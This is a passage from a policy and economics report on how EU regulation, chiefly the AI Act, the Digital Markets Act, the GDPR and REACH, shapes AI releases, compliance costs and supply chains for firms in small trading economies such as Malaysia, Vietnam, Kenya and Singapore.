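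Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, is the clearest example of a split. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not launch the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for a later launch. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. Apple said the Commission's reading of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the DMA stopped it from launching new products.

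Yet in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple also promised the assistant to EU users of its Mac computers and Vision headsets. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, but not those of the Mac or the headset. Apple delayed Siri AI only on the devices whose operating systems the law covered, so F must have been small even for a complicated product.

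Meta split its products another way, by offering Europeans a text-only model. It already made text models for everyone, so this cost it almost nothing extra. A firm with several products can often do the same, but a firm with only one has to build a reduced version or not sell in Europe.

Some small developers also cut features. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology firms had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulations, while 60% had not. The survey appears to be by ACT, a trade association for small app and software firms that has an interest in lighter rules. It doesn't show whether the developers kept those features for customers outside Europe, so it's unclear whether they sold one version or two.

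Customers can get around a regional split by using a VPN, which hides their location. Fortune (2025) reports that by January 2025, guides had spread online for Europeans on how to reach blocked tools this way, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora. A supplier that has made a reasonable effort to block Europeans probably risks little from this. If the risk were large, splitting would cost much more.

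The delays have become rarer. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or UK. It suggests this is because regulators have clarified how data protection law applies, and companies now have proper compliance departments and more reason to sell widely. US policy may now be the greater obstacle to European access. US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the restricted Mythos, although it has since released a newer Fable.

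Changes in European law could push suppliers toward one version or toward separate ones. The European Parliament is considering data rules that would make AI development easier, and the EU is reviewing its copyright rules (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). A strict copyright rule would affect training, so suppliers would find it harder to comply by changing only the European version.

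### Britain, Switzerland and Norway

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but had fewer delays in AI releases than the EU, so legal texts alone do not decide what suppliers do. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta planned to release in Britain models that it withheld from the EU. GovAI attributes the difference in delays to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Britain also got access without delay to whichever model ranked highest at the time, while the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

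Norway applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, while Switzerland has its own data protection law. This difference mattered little when OpenAI launched Sora in December 2024. The company left out the whole Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, then opened the service to all of them together nearly three months later. Its advanced voice mode also reached Switzerland and Norway at the same time as the EU.

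Apple and Meta have limited their European restrictions to the EU. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 grants no rights in its multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. Swiss, Norwegian and British firms can use the models.

The EU's neighbours received the ordinary version when a supplier applied its restrictions only within the EU, but had to wait when it applied them to the whole region. Treating Europe as one block saves a supplier some legal work, and the sales it postpones in Switzerland are too small to justify a separate decision. A small economy can therefore lose access because of a law that doesn't apply there.

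Countries further away usually got the ordinary product, and Meta's policy gives their firms an advantage. The policy does not restrict end users of products that contain Meta's models, so a firm in Penang can build on Llama 4 and sell the result in Lyon, while a French competitor cannot build on it. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a model's maker has clearly excluded the EU market, a firm that brings the model there inside its own product counts as the model's provider. The Penang firm would then need a copyright policy and a summary of training data for a model it did not train. Meta's policy may not count as such an exclusion, because it allows European end users, but a small exporter that relied on this would be taking a risk.

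### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

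A lab's signature on the EU code of practice is better evidence that it will sell a single version than its launch dates are, because the copyright and safety commitments concern how it collects data and tests its models. A lab that follows a publisher's instructions when it gathers training data does so for every customer of the resulting model. But the larger labs already had their own safety policies, so the code may have changed less than the signatures suggest. Meta, which withheld the most from Europe, was also the one that refused to sign. Both choices are consistent with treating the EU as a market it can postpone, though Meta still has to follow the Act for any model it sells there.

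Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports broader evidence from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those mentioned the AI Act, which makes about 205 companies. Of these, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, which the foundation calls a Brussels effect that is visible but not yet broad. That is about 96 companies, or 3% of the whole sample.

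Many of these foreign companies probably have a legal obligation to follow the Act, although the article's opening says they have none. American technology and healthcare firms with large sales in Europe made up much of the group, and non-EU European firms, mainly British, Swiss and Norwegian, accounted for about 24%. A company that cites the Act because it sells in Germany is complying with a condition of selling there. The disclosures describe policies and don't show whether any product changed. Only 12.4% of all the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions.

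The Act may also influence open models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines references to the Act in model documentation, user discussions and records of file changes on Hugging Face. It starts from the premise that little is known about how developers there are responding in practice.

### What firms did about the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so there is more evidence on how firms reacted to it than to the AI Act. According to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, multinationals at first found it easier to adopt GDPR-style standards everywhere, and some later changed only their European services. The article gives no figures for either group. Frankenreiter's study of privacy policies, by contrast, suggests that most American services treated Europe separately from early on.

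The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European visitors on the day the GDPR began to apply, and more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in Europe two months later, according to Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry. *USA Today* instead gave Europeans a separate version of its site without the usual advertising trackers. For a local newspaper with few European readers, even the cheapest second version was not worth making. Americans were nearly its whole audience, so a single compliant version would have reduced its advertising income from almost every reader.

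OpenAI's experience in Italy shows that a single case can lead a supplier to make some changes only for Europe and others for all users. The Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in spring 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In the same week, it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their own chats out of training. OpenAI did not say that the setting was a response to Italy, but the timing suggests a connection. The authority later fined OpenAI 15 million euros. ActuIA reports that a court in Rome overturned the fine in early 2026 because the Irish regulator had become responsible for the company, so the underlying questions about ChatGPT and personal data remain open.

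The largest measurement comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because the data come from one store over a few years, something else that changed in 2018 could explain part of the drop. Still, the result is very different from the survey of Penang manufacturers, in which 1.8% had changed export markets because of chemical rules. An app developer has often invested little and can withdraw an app easily, whereas a factory has machines to pay for. The Play Store data also include apps that disappeared, whereas the survey missed firms that had closed. The fall in new apps is a rough measure of products that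 developers never launched.

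## Who pays for compliance, the exporter or the customer?

A developer that pulls an app from Europe loses its sales there, and European users lose access to the app. Firms that stay can try to recover the cost of compliance by charging more. How much they recover depends largely on whether their competitors face the same cost.

### Pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a compliance cost that reaches buyers as a higher price. Economists calculate it from two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price they receive rises 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut purchases when the price they pay rises 1%.

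Suppose a rule adds 40 euros a tonne to the costs of every supplier in a competitive market, and the price rises by p. Buyers purchase less, in proportion to p times the elasticity of demand. Suppliers now keep 40 − p less on each tonne, so they produce less, in proportion to that loss times the elasticity of supply. The market settles where the two cuts are equal:

demand elasticity × p = supply elasticity × (40 − p).

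The buyers' share of the cost, p / 40, is therefore

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

If the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear two thirds of the cost, or about 27 euros a tonne, and suppliers bear the other 13. In this model the split is the same whichever side is legally required to pay. An importer that has to test each tonne offers the producer less, and a producer that has to test asks for more.

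The result changes if the rule raises costs only for foreign exporters. Suppose they have a quarter of the market, and the other suppliers also have a supply elasticity of 2. If the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their total purchases by 1%, which equals 4% of the exporters' sales. The other suppliers expand by 2%, which takes another 6% of the exporters' sales. The exporters therefore face a demand elasticity of 10, and buyers bear only 2 / (2 + 10), or one sixth, of the cost. The exporters get back less than 7 of the 40 euros. If they had only 1% of the market, they would get back about 27 cents.

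Firms from small trading economies can often pass compliance costs on to customers in one market but not in another. REACH and the AI Act also bind European producers, so prices in Europe can rise to cover much of any cost per unit. But an exporter that sells its compliant version in Jakarta competes with firms that never had to comply, so it can recover almost nothing there. It can also recover almost nothing of the costs that only foreign suppliers have, such as a representative's fees.

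### Two tonnes or two thousand

Registration is a fixed cost. Once a firm has paid it, the next tonne costs no more to supply, so the firm has no new reason to raise its price. Customers bear fixed costs mainly when some suppliers leave the market and the remaining ones face less competition.

Suppose a registration costs 50,000 euros and the firm spreads this over ten years, ignoring interest. The firm then pays 5,000 euros a year, which is 2,500 euros a tonne if it sells two tonnes a year and 2.50 euros a tonne if it sells 2,000. If each tonne earns 600 euros before this cost, the small seller earns only 1,200 euros a year and would do better to stop selling, while the large seller gives up less than 1% of its earnings.

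REACH softens this by requiring less data at low tonnages. The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study by outside consultants, has the best figures on what registrants paid. They give each registrant's share of the cost per substance, in euros.

| Tonnes a year | Median | Average | Range | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20,000 | 34,794 | 543 to 150,000 | 19 |
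| 10 to 100 | 45,000 | 69,676 | 2,000 to 330,000 | 24 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 50,000 | 76,848 | 5,435 to 555,556 | 86 |
| Over 1,000 | 63,886 | 81,364 | 21,070 to 428,571 | 43 |

The median cost is now 1,000 euros a tonne each year for the firm with two tonnes and about 3.20 euros a tonne for the firm with 2,000 tonnes. The gap has shrunk from a thousandfold to about three hundredfold. The samples are small, and costs vary widely because they depend on how dangerous the substance is and how many other companies share the file.

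Smaller companies did not pay much more than large ones for each registration. Their average was higher in three of the four bands and lower in the fourth, and the consultants drew no firm conclusion about the size of the difference. Smaller companies are at a disadvantage because they spread the cost over fewer tonnes. Pelkmans, Schrefler and Gubbels (2013), in *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs*, quote a firm that had to pay 40,000 euros for access to other companies' data for a niche product of 300 to 400 tonnes a year, while companies selling over 1,000 tonnes paid 60,000. The niche firm therefore paid at least 100 euros per tonne of yearly sales, and its larger rivals paid less than 60.

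The 2015 study also shows that, for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, the Commission had overestimated testing costs and underestimated registration costs before it proposed REACH. It had expected testing to cost about 135,000 euros per substance and registration work about 38,000. Testing and other data actually cost about 34,000 and registration work about 83,000. The total, including safety data sheets, came to 153,000 euros, against a forecast of 193,000. Some of the saving on tests may have come from companies skipping tests they should have done. When the German environment agency checked 1,932 files for substances above 1,000 tonnes, it found 58% deficient.

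Pelkmans and colleagues report an estimate of 2.1 billion euros in direct costs for the first round of registrations, in 2010, against the 1.1 billion forecast in 2003. The Commission had expected computer models to replace many tests, but they replaced few, and it had not foreseen the cost of buying access to data.

### What happened to prices and products

Most companies absorbed the cost of the 2013 chemical registrations, and about 20% raised their prices to recover it, according to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018). Oil and gas prices affected customer prices more than these costs did. In an earlier survey that Pelkmans and colleagues cite, between 13% and 18.5% of companies in most groups raised prices frequently or always, compared with 5% of distributors. The increases were often 3 to 5%, and occasionally 25%.

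These results are roughly what one would expect of a fixed cost, but they don't measure how much of that cost firms passed on to customers. A company that answered "yes" may have recovered a tenth of its costs or all of them. The surveys also missed firms that had already left the market. Interviewees told Pelkmans and colleagues that niche chemicals could become more expensive as competitors dropped out, but that nobody could raise commodity prices. The interviews were few and took place within four weeks, so they are more useful as a check on the surveys than as evidence on their own.

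Customers also lost products. Almost a third of the companies surveyed for the Commission said they had been affected by the withdrawal of a substance because of registration costs. Most of the substances withdrawn for economic reasons were speciality chemicals with small volumes and low margins, as the two-tonne example suggests. Two thirds of the affected companies looked for a substitute, and a third changed their manufacturing process. A customer that has to redesign a paint because an additive is no longer sold bears a cost of REACH even if no price has changed. The Commission found no evidence of major harm across the EU, although an individual formulator could still be badly affected.

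Some suppliers cut their sales instead of withdrawing. Several firms that Pelkmans and colleagues interviewed had reduced the volume of certain substances to postpone registration. One said that extra orders could be a problem because they might push it into a higher band.

The most worrying reports for exporters outside Europe are that customers may switch to European suppliers. Two interviewees said they might "buy European" if proving that a foreign chemical complied cost more than they saved on its price. Companies that had invested in checking a supplier also found it harder to change to another, according to the Commission's 2015 study. This protects exporters already in the market and makes it harder for new ones to enter.

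The effect on the EU's own competitiveness seems to have been small. Two thirds of companies in the 2015 study reported no change in their position against rivals outside Europe. Among companies that gave an opinion on particular factors, 56% said REACH had raised their operating costs, and only 3% said it had helped them open new markets outside the EU. A separate model estimated the loss of EU chemical exports at 0.01%, though the European Commission draws no firm conclusion from it. Registering a new chemical cost about as much in the EU as in other large markets, more than in some and less than in others.

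*Cumulative Cost Assessment for the EU Chemical Industry* (Maroulis, de Kettenis and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the main EU laws together cost chemical companies about 2% of turnover, or 12% of value added, a year. Laws on chemicals, including REACH, pesticide rules and labelling, made up 29% of this, about 3.5% of value added. The estimate is based on detailed data from 31 companies, adjusted with a survey of 90, and the researchers claim only that it is the right order of magnitude. It is a useful comparison for the much larger estimates from Asia below.

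### Exporters in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific

Governments of poorer countries feared that REACH would shut out their exports. In 2005 ministers from the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, 79 countries with historical ties to Europe, expressed "deep concern", especially about minerals, metals and small-scale miners. The European Parliament then paid for a study of the question.

Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues (2007), in *Implications of REACH for Developing Countries*, found only isolated cases in which REACH might cause trouble. They listed every category of goods that REACH might cover and averaged 79 countries' exports of those goods to the EU over 2002 to 2004. In 55 of the countries, these exports were negligible, meaning under 1% of GDP, under 10 million euros a year and under 1,000 tonnes in every category. Across all 79 countries, they came to 1.4% of GDP. They exceeded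 10% only in Mozambique and Suriname, which sold mostly aluminium.

Over 90% of the exports were mining products, and most came from multinationals or large national companies. For these firms, registration is a small fixed cost spread over a large volume. A single registration at 50,000 euros would equal about 0.01% of Mozambique's annual sales to the EU, which were 561 million euros. For the Comoros, which sold 3 million euros' worth of goods, mostly essential oils, it would equal 1.7%, and several small producers might each need one. Ackerman and colleagues thought that producers of essential oils, which Madagascar and Côte d'Ivoire also export, most needed information and help.

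The study was a forecast from trade data, so it cannot show what exporters actually paid. It also measured the exposure of whole countries, so it could miss a village distillery that loses its only European buyer. But it suggests that a country's size is a poor guide to the burden, and that how much each exporter sells of each substance matters more.

### Three estimates from Malaysia and Vietnam

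Researchers used the IDE-JETRO surveys of manufacturers in Penang and Vietnam to measure the running cost of compliance, rather than the one-off cost of adapting. They published three versions of the analysis, with very different results.

| Version | Added cost from RoHS | Added cost from REACH | Predicted compliance from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12.5% | 12.7% | Exports, foreign ownership, place in a global supply chain |
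| 2015 | 57% | 73% | Requests about chemicals, ISO certificates, trouble finding materials |
| 2017 | 2.2% | 1.5% | The same questions as in 2015, with predictions kept between 0 and 100% |

The percentages cover only spending on labour and capital. They leave out the extra cost of materials such as lead-free solder, because nobody had data on material prices.

In all three versions, the researchers used instrumental variables, as they did for exports. They predicted each firm's chance of complying from factors that should affect its costs only through compliance, then tested whether firms with a higher predicted chance had higher costs, controlling for size, wages and industry.

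*Estimating the effect of chemical safety standards on firm performance* (Otsuki, Michida and colleagues, 2014) predicted compliance from whether a firm exported, was a multinational or belonged to a global supply chain, all of which can easily affect costs directly. Its estimate that RoHS compliance raises costs by 12.5% also appears to be a misreading. The model's outcome is the logarithm of cost, and the coefficient on RoHS was 12.46. Taken literally, this means that compliance multiplies costs by more than 250,000. Something was therefore wrong with the model, and reading the coefficient as a percentage does not fix it. A simpler model in the same paper showed no significant effect.

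In the 2015 version, Otsuki and colleagues changed the variables used for prediction and got coefficients of 0.574 and 0.731, which they read as 57% and 73%. Because the scale is logarithmic, the exact increases would be 78% and 108%. The margin of error for RoHS runs from about 4% to about 200%. The data also changed without explanation. The Vietnamese firms' average sales were 51.2 million dollars in the first version and 5.2 million in the second, and their labour and capital costs were 30.6 million and 3.2 million. The Malaysian averages stayed the same.

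A figure of 57% is also hard to reconcile with the firms' accounts. The average Malaysian firm in the data spent 15.9 million dollars on labour and capital and had sales of 23.7 million. Raising that spending by 57% would cost another 9 million dollars, more than the 7.8 million left for materials and everything else. Firms in that position would have had to raise prices steeply or stop selling to Europe. Almost no firms in Penang expected a higher price, and fewer than 2% changed markets.

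Honda and Otsuki (2017), in *Effects of Chemical Safety Standards on Production Cost in Malaysia and Vietnam*, revised the analysis again and arrived at 2.2% and 1.5%. Their method, unlike the earlier one, cannot predict that a firm's chance of complying is below zero or above 100%. Their estimates are the most believable of the three pairs, partly because they are in line with the 3.5% of value added that Maroulis and colleagues found for all chemicals laws in the EU. But the method still predicts compliance partly from a firm's trouble finding materials, which probably raises its costs whether or not it complies.

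Compliance probably raised running costs for these manufacturers, since every version of the estimate shows an increase. The amount is too uncertain for governments to quote 57% or 73% as the cost of European rules. Suppliers in Penang seem to have borne most of the cost. They complied to avoid rejection by customers who could buy the same plastic part from a neighbouring supplier.

### What a high-risk AI system costs

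Nobody has yet measured what the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cost, because they do not apply until December 2027. The published figures are forecasts, and most date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act.

The Commission expected a supplier to spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system costing 170,000 euros to develop. Verifying that the system complied would add 3,000 to 7,500 euros. It also expected the customer to spend 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

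The study behind these figures put the full cost of the requirements much higher, at 29,277 euros per system. The largest items were accuracy and robustness (10,733 euros) and human oversight (7,764 euros), followed by documentation, information for users and training data. The Commission reached a lower figure largely because it counted oversight as the customer's cost and assumed that a careful developer would do some of the work anyway.

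Critics focused on the quality management system that the Act requires. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, warned that a small firm could face costs of up to 400,000 euros, which would cut the profits of a company with a turnover of 10 million euros by 40%. The 400,000 euros is roughly the sum of the study's highest price for setting up such a system, 330,000 euros, and one year's maintenance at 71,400 euros. The study's researchers replied that only firms without a quality management system would need to pay for one. This is a fair correction for a maker of medical devices, which probably has a system already, but a software start-up in Penang may well not.

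When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it expected its whole digital package, which also covered data and cookie rules, to save firms up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. That total is not enough to work out a cost per AI system.

The table shows the yearly cost per customer, in euros, for a vendor with one high-risk product, with the 2021 estimates spread over five years.

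| | Ten customers | Ten thousand customers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and verification only (9,000 to 14,500 in all) | 180 to 290 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| New quality management system, with upkeep | 11,000 to 13,740 | 11 to 14 |

If the CV-sorting program from Penang costs 2,000 euros a year, a vendor with ten customers can afford the cost in the first row but not the second. It would need about 550 customers before a new quality management system, at the lower price, cost less than a tenth of its subscription revenue. The small vendor cannot pass the cost on either, because a rival with ten thousand customers can recover its whole bill by charging each customer an extra 14 euros a year, and no personnel manager will pay thousands more for a similar program. Customers therefore bear little of the cost as long as a large vendor stays in the market. If only small vendors offer a specialised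 product, such as a program that sorts applications written in Vietnamese, its price will rise sharply or it will disappear.

The cost of human oversight differs because it is mostly wages and falls on the customer. At 5,000 euros a year, it would be more than twice the price of the program. All high-risk hiring systems need oversight, so the cost does not favour one vendor over another, but a recruiter can avoid it by reading applications without AI. Vendors may have to lower their prices to keep small employers as customers, and would then bear part of a cost that the law assigns to the employer.

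The Commission's record on chemicals regulation is a reason to treat all of these figures with caution. Its cost estimate for the first round of REACH registrations was nearly 50% too low. Its total for the second round was about right, but only because it overestimated testing costs and underestimated paperwork costs. Most of the AI Act's requirements are closer to paperwork than to testing.

### Could standards replace the shared data file?

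An AI vendor cannot buy into a shared data file as a chemical producer can, but this may cost it less than one would expect. In the Commission's 2015 study, a typical registrant of a substance between 100 and 1,000 tonnes spent about 14,700 euros on data and 9,300 on dealing with its fellow registrants. There were 2.3 registrants per substance on average, so a firm buying all the data alone would have spent about 33,900 euros. Sharing therefore saved roughly 19,000 euros on data, or about 10,000 after coordination costs, which is roughly a tenth of what registration would otherwise have cost. Firms that shared with many others saved more.

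A harmonised standard gives firms only a common method, so the vendor in Penang would still have to test its program on its own data and record how often it wrongly rejected qualified women or older applicants. But consultants could sell the same set of procedures to hundreds of firms. Since the quality management system is the largest fixed cost in the 2021 estimates, a good standard could save a small AI vendor more than shared data saved a typical chemical producer.

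Even if a standard halved the yearly cost of the quality management system to 55,000 euros, the smallest vendors would still struggle to cover it. A vendor with ten customers would need 5,500 euros from each, while one with 300 would need about 180 euros from each, which it might recover or absorb. Large companies also have more staff to send to the committees that write standards, and procedures that suit a company with a compliance department may be burdensome for one with twelve employees.

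A large lab that tests a general-purpose model has to inform the firms that build on it, so hundreds of small vendors can draw on the same tests. The lab can spread the cost over all its customers. But the information covers the underlying model, not the vendor's product, and a model that passes general tests may still sort job applications badly.

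## How do the rules reach firms and labs that do not sell to Europe?

Many firms in small trading economies build or use AI but have no customers in Europe, and the AI Act puts no duties on them. It can still change how they work, because their customers or suppliers may sell to Europe.

### Demands that travel down a chain

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm in Lagos, which pays a company in Nairobi to label old loan records as repaid or defaulted. The Lagos firm supplies a high-risk system, so once the rules for such systems apply, it will have to show that its training data are sound. To do that, it needs to know who labelled the records, what instructions they followed and how often they made mistakes. Its contract therefore requires the Nairobi company to provide this information, even though that company has never dealt with a European customer.

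Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written contract with the firms that supply its components or services, setting out what information, technical access and help they will give. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that a company does not become a provider by labeling data, testing models or renting out computing. Its obligations come mostly from the contract, and the most likely penalty for breaking them is losing the customer.

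Customers often ask for more than the Act requires. The Frankfurt bank also has to follow EU rules on outsourcing and digital resilience, as well as its own risk standards. It may want test results, a list of known weaknesses, a warning before any update and the right to send auditors. Okoro and Radeljić advise suppliers to negotiate such requests instead of assuming the law requires them. They also ask European customers not to demand "full AI Act compliance" from every supplier, since a small firm that signs such a clause promises something it cannot check. A contract also cannot change who counts as the provider, so the Lagos firm is the provider if it sells the system under its own name.

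AI work is harder for customers to check than manufactured parts. The electronics company that ran a supply chain in Vietnam could test a plastic part on delivery. A buyer of labelled loan records can relabel a sample to count the errors, but can't tell from the records whether the borrowers' bank had permission to share them, and has to rely on the supplier's paperwork for that.

### One certificate or many questionnaires

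A supplier with many customers would rather be assessed once than fill in a different questionnaire for each of them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, may help. It sets out a management system for AI, which covers who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks and how it improves its procedures. Outside auditors can certify that a firm has such a system, as they do for environmental management under ISO 14001.

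If answering one customer's questionnaire costs a firm 1,500 euros a year in staff time and a certificate costs 18,000 euros a year (both figures are invented), the certificate breaks even at 12 customers, provided they all accept it in place of their own forms. If half of them insist on their own forms, the firm needs 24 customers. Customers may well insist on them, since a third of manufacturers in Penang had to report the chemicals in their products in several formats.

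ISO 14001 spread through trade, and ISO/IEC 42001 could spread the same way. But a firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can still sell a program that misjudges borrowers, just as a factory certified under ISO 14001 can sell a product that contains lead. The certificate also doesn't give the presumption of compliance with the AI Act that a harmonised standard would. A European customer can use the certificate to shortlist suppliers, but will still need test results for the system it wants to buy.

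### Four African countries

Okoro and Radeljić apply these questions to banks, technology companies and fintechs (firms that sell financial services through software) in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They distinguish four kinds of exposure. The Act may apply to a firm directly, or a contract may pass its requirements on to the firm. Firms may in practice have to show good AI governance to win European business. Finally, a local regulator or an investor may ask about a firm's AI even if it is unclear whether the Act applies.

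They analysed the Act, then national laws, AI strategies, company disclosures and news reports, giving binding law the most weight. They also compared the same business scenarios across all four countries.

| African firm | Its role under the AI Act | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech that sells credit scoring to an EU bank | Probably provider of a high-risk system | The Act, and the bank's own terms |
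| Bank that uses a European vendor's system at home | Deployer, normally outside the Act's territory | The vendor's instructions and restrictions |
| Company that labels data for an AI developer | Usually none | A written agreement |
| Subsidiary that uses a system its parent group chose | Depends on who controls it and where people use the output | Group policy, perhaps without the technical file |

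The legal analysis came out the same in all four countries. A fintech in Cairo that scores borrowers for an EU bank has the same role under the Act as one in Lagos. The countries differ in what local law has already made firms do. All four have data protection laws, financial supervisors and some national AI strategy or policy framework. A bank that has mapped its personal data for a privacy regulator has done part of the work of listing its AI systems. But a firm can't use these laws to work out whether it is a provider or a deployer, or whether anybody in the EU uses its output. Okoro and Radeljić think that South African firms mainly need to connect well-established governance to the Act's categories, while Kenyan lenders need to turn their controls on digital credit into evidence about AI.

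They also found that the firm that needs the evidence may not be the one that holds it. A bank with mature procedures may know little about a vendor's model, and a fintech may have detailed test results but no record of its legal role. They inferred these possibilities from documents and did not observe particular firms.

For each AI system, they recommend seven steps: map its links to the EU, enter it in an inventory, classify the firm's role and the system's risk, assign responsibility, strengthen contracts, keep evidence, and monitor the system in use. A firm can score itself on each part from 0 (unaware) to 4 (independently assured). They advise against averaging the scores, because a high score for governance could hide a complete lack of vendor documents. A start-up can do much less at first, but it should identify its EU connections, keep a basic inventory, write down what each system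 is for and read its vendors' terms.

Okoro and Radeljić interviewed nobody, saw no confidential contracts or internal records, and did not score any real company on their scale. Their study therefore explains how a European rule could reach a firm in Nairobi, but it can't show how many firms have received such demands or how ready they are. It also gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, although the Digital Omnibus had already postponed them to December 2027. African suppliers have more time than the study suggests, unless their customers put the requirements into contracts early.

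### What comes with a borrowed model

European rules may affect a firm through the AI products it buys. A bank in Nairobi that uses a German vendor's credit-scoring system for Kenyan borrowers is outside the EU AI Act as long as nobody uses the scores in the EU. But unless the vendor makes a separate version for other markets, the bank still gets the logs, human-oversight controls and limits on use that the vendor designed for Europe.

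A firm may not receive the documents for an AI system it uses. A vendor can refuse to share information by citing trade secrets, and a subsidiary may have no access to the contract under which its parent bought the system. Okoro and Radeljić advise a bank in this position to record what is missing, ask for it, and then either restrict its use of the system or formally accept the risk.

A firm may also acquire new duties by changing a system it has bought. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the Nairobi bank puts its own brand on the German system and offers it only to other lenders in East Africa, it has no EU duties. If a lender in Lisbon then signs up, the bank becomes the provider of a system it did not build, and it depends on the German vendor for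 most of the technical file. The bank would benefit from securing access to that file before its first European sale.

Firms and labs that build on a general-purpose model are also affected by what its maker did or failed to do. AI Singapore, a national programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. It has based recent versions on models from three countries. The table shows whether their makers have published the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. The grades for transparency and usefulness come from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin. In early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 such summaries.

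| SEA-LION version | Underlying model | EU training summary for the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-SEA-LION v4 (February 2026) | Apertus, Switzerland | Published, A and A+ |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4.5 | Qwen3.6, China | None listed |
| Nemotron-SEA-LION v4.8 (September 2026) | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, United States | Published, B and C+ |

European rules reached the Apertus version of SEA-LION through the model it was built on. Apertus's Swiss developers left out websites that had refused AI crawlers, partly to comply with the AI Act. AI Singapore then trained the model further in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using 6.4 million examples, according to Featherless' *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026). A user in Jakarta therefore has a model whose original training data was filtered partly to comply with EU law. AI Singapore chose other models for later versions, so this effect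 lasts only as long as the compliant model is also a good one to build on.

Firms and labs also inherit licence terms from the models they build on. SEA-LION's developers prefer the permissive MIT licence, but a version based on Meta's Llama may have to carry the restrictions in Meta's licence. Developers can also leave safety work to the firms that use their models, such as a small company in Hanoi building a chatbot. The model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* states that the model has not had safety training and tells developers to do their own.

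Some inherited limits do not come from law. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's splitting method produces about five times as many tokens in Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the earlier SEA-LION method did. Where a service charges by the token, the same Tamil text could cost about five times as much to process. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's method because replacing it would have meant changing other trained parts of the model.

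A small economy has good reason to accept these limits, because adapting an existing model can take far less computing than training one from scratch. AI Singapore did the first stage of adapting the larger v4.8 model on 32 chips in under eight days, while the Swiss used up to 4,096 chips to train theirs. The two stages of adaptation together raised the larger model's score on AI Singapore's tests for Southeast Asian languages from 49 to 63.

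### Who decides for Guatemala?

Some critics object to these indirect routes on democratic grounds. Guatemala has no AI law, though it signed the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, a statement of principles on AI, with 20 other countries. If European rules arrive first, through contracts and imported software, officials Guatemalans did not elect will have decided questions that the Guatemalan Congress has not yet debated. Firms that have paid to comply may then lobby Congress to impose the same costs on their competitors. Guatemala could end up with a law that does not suit its budget or its shortage of specialists.

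This argument concerns policy space, the range of choices a government can still make for itself. It isn't evidence that any Guatemalan firm has changed a product. The argument applies more strongly to inputs than to contracts. A contract clause binds only the firms that accept it, and Congress can legislate as it likes for everyone else. But if a supplier has removed a feature or trained a model without certain data, Congress can't restore the feature or the data. It would have to pay for a model of its own, which few small countries can afford.

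### Apertus, SEA-LION and Falcon

Switzerland has funded its own language model, Apertus. Its two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, founded the Swiss National AI Institute in 2024 with 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and released the model in 2025.

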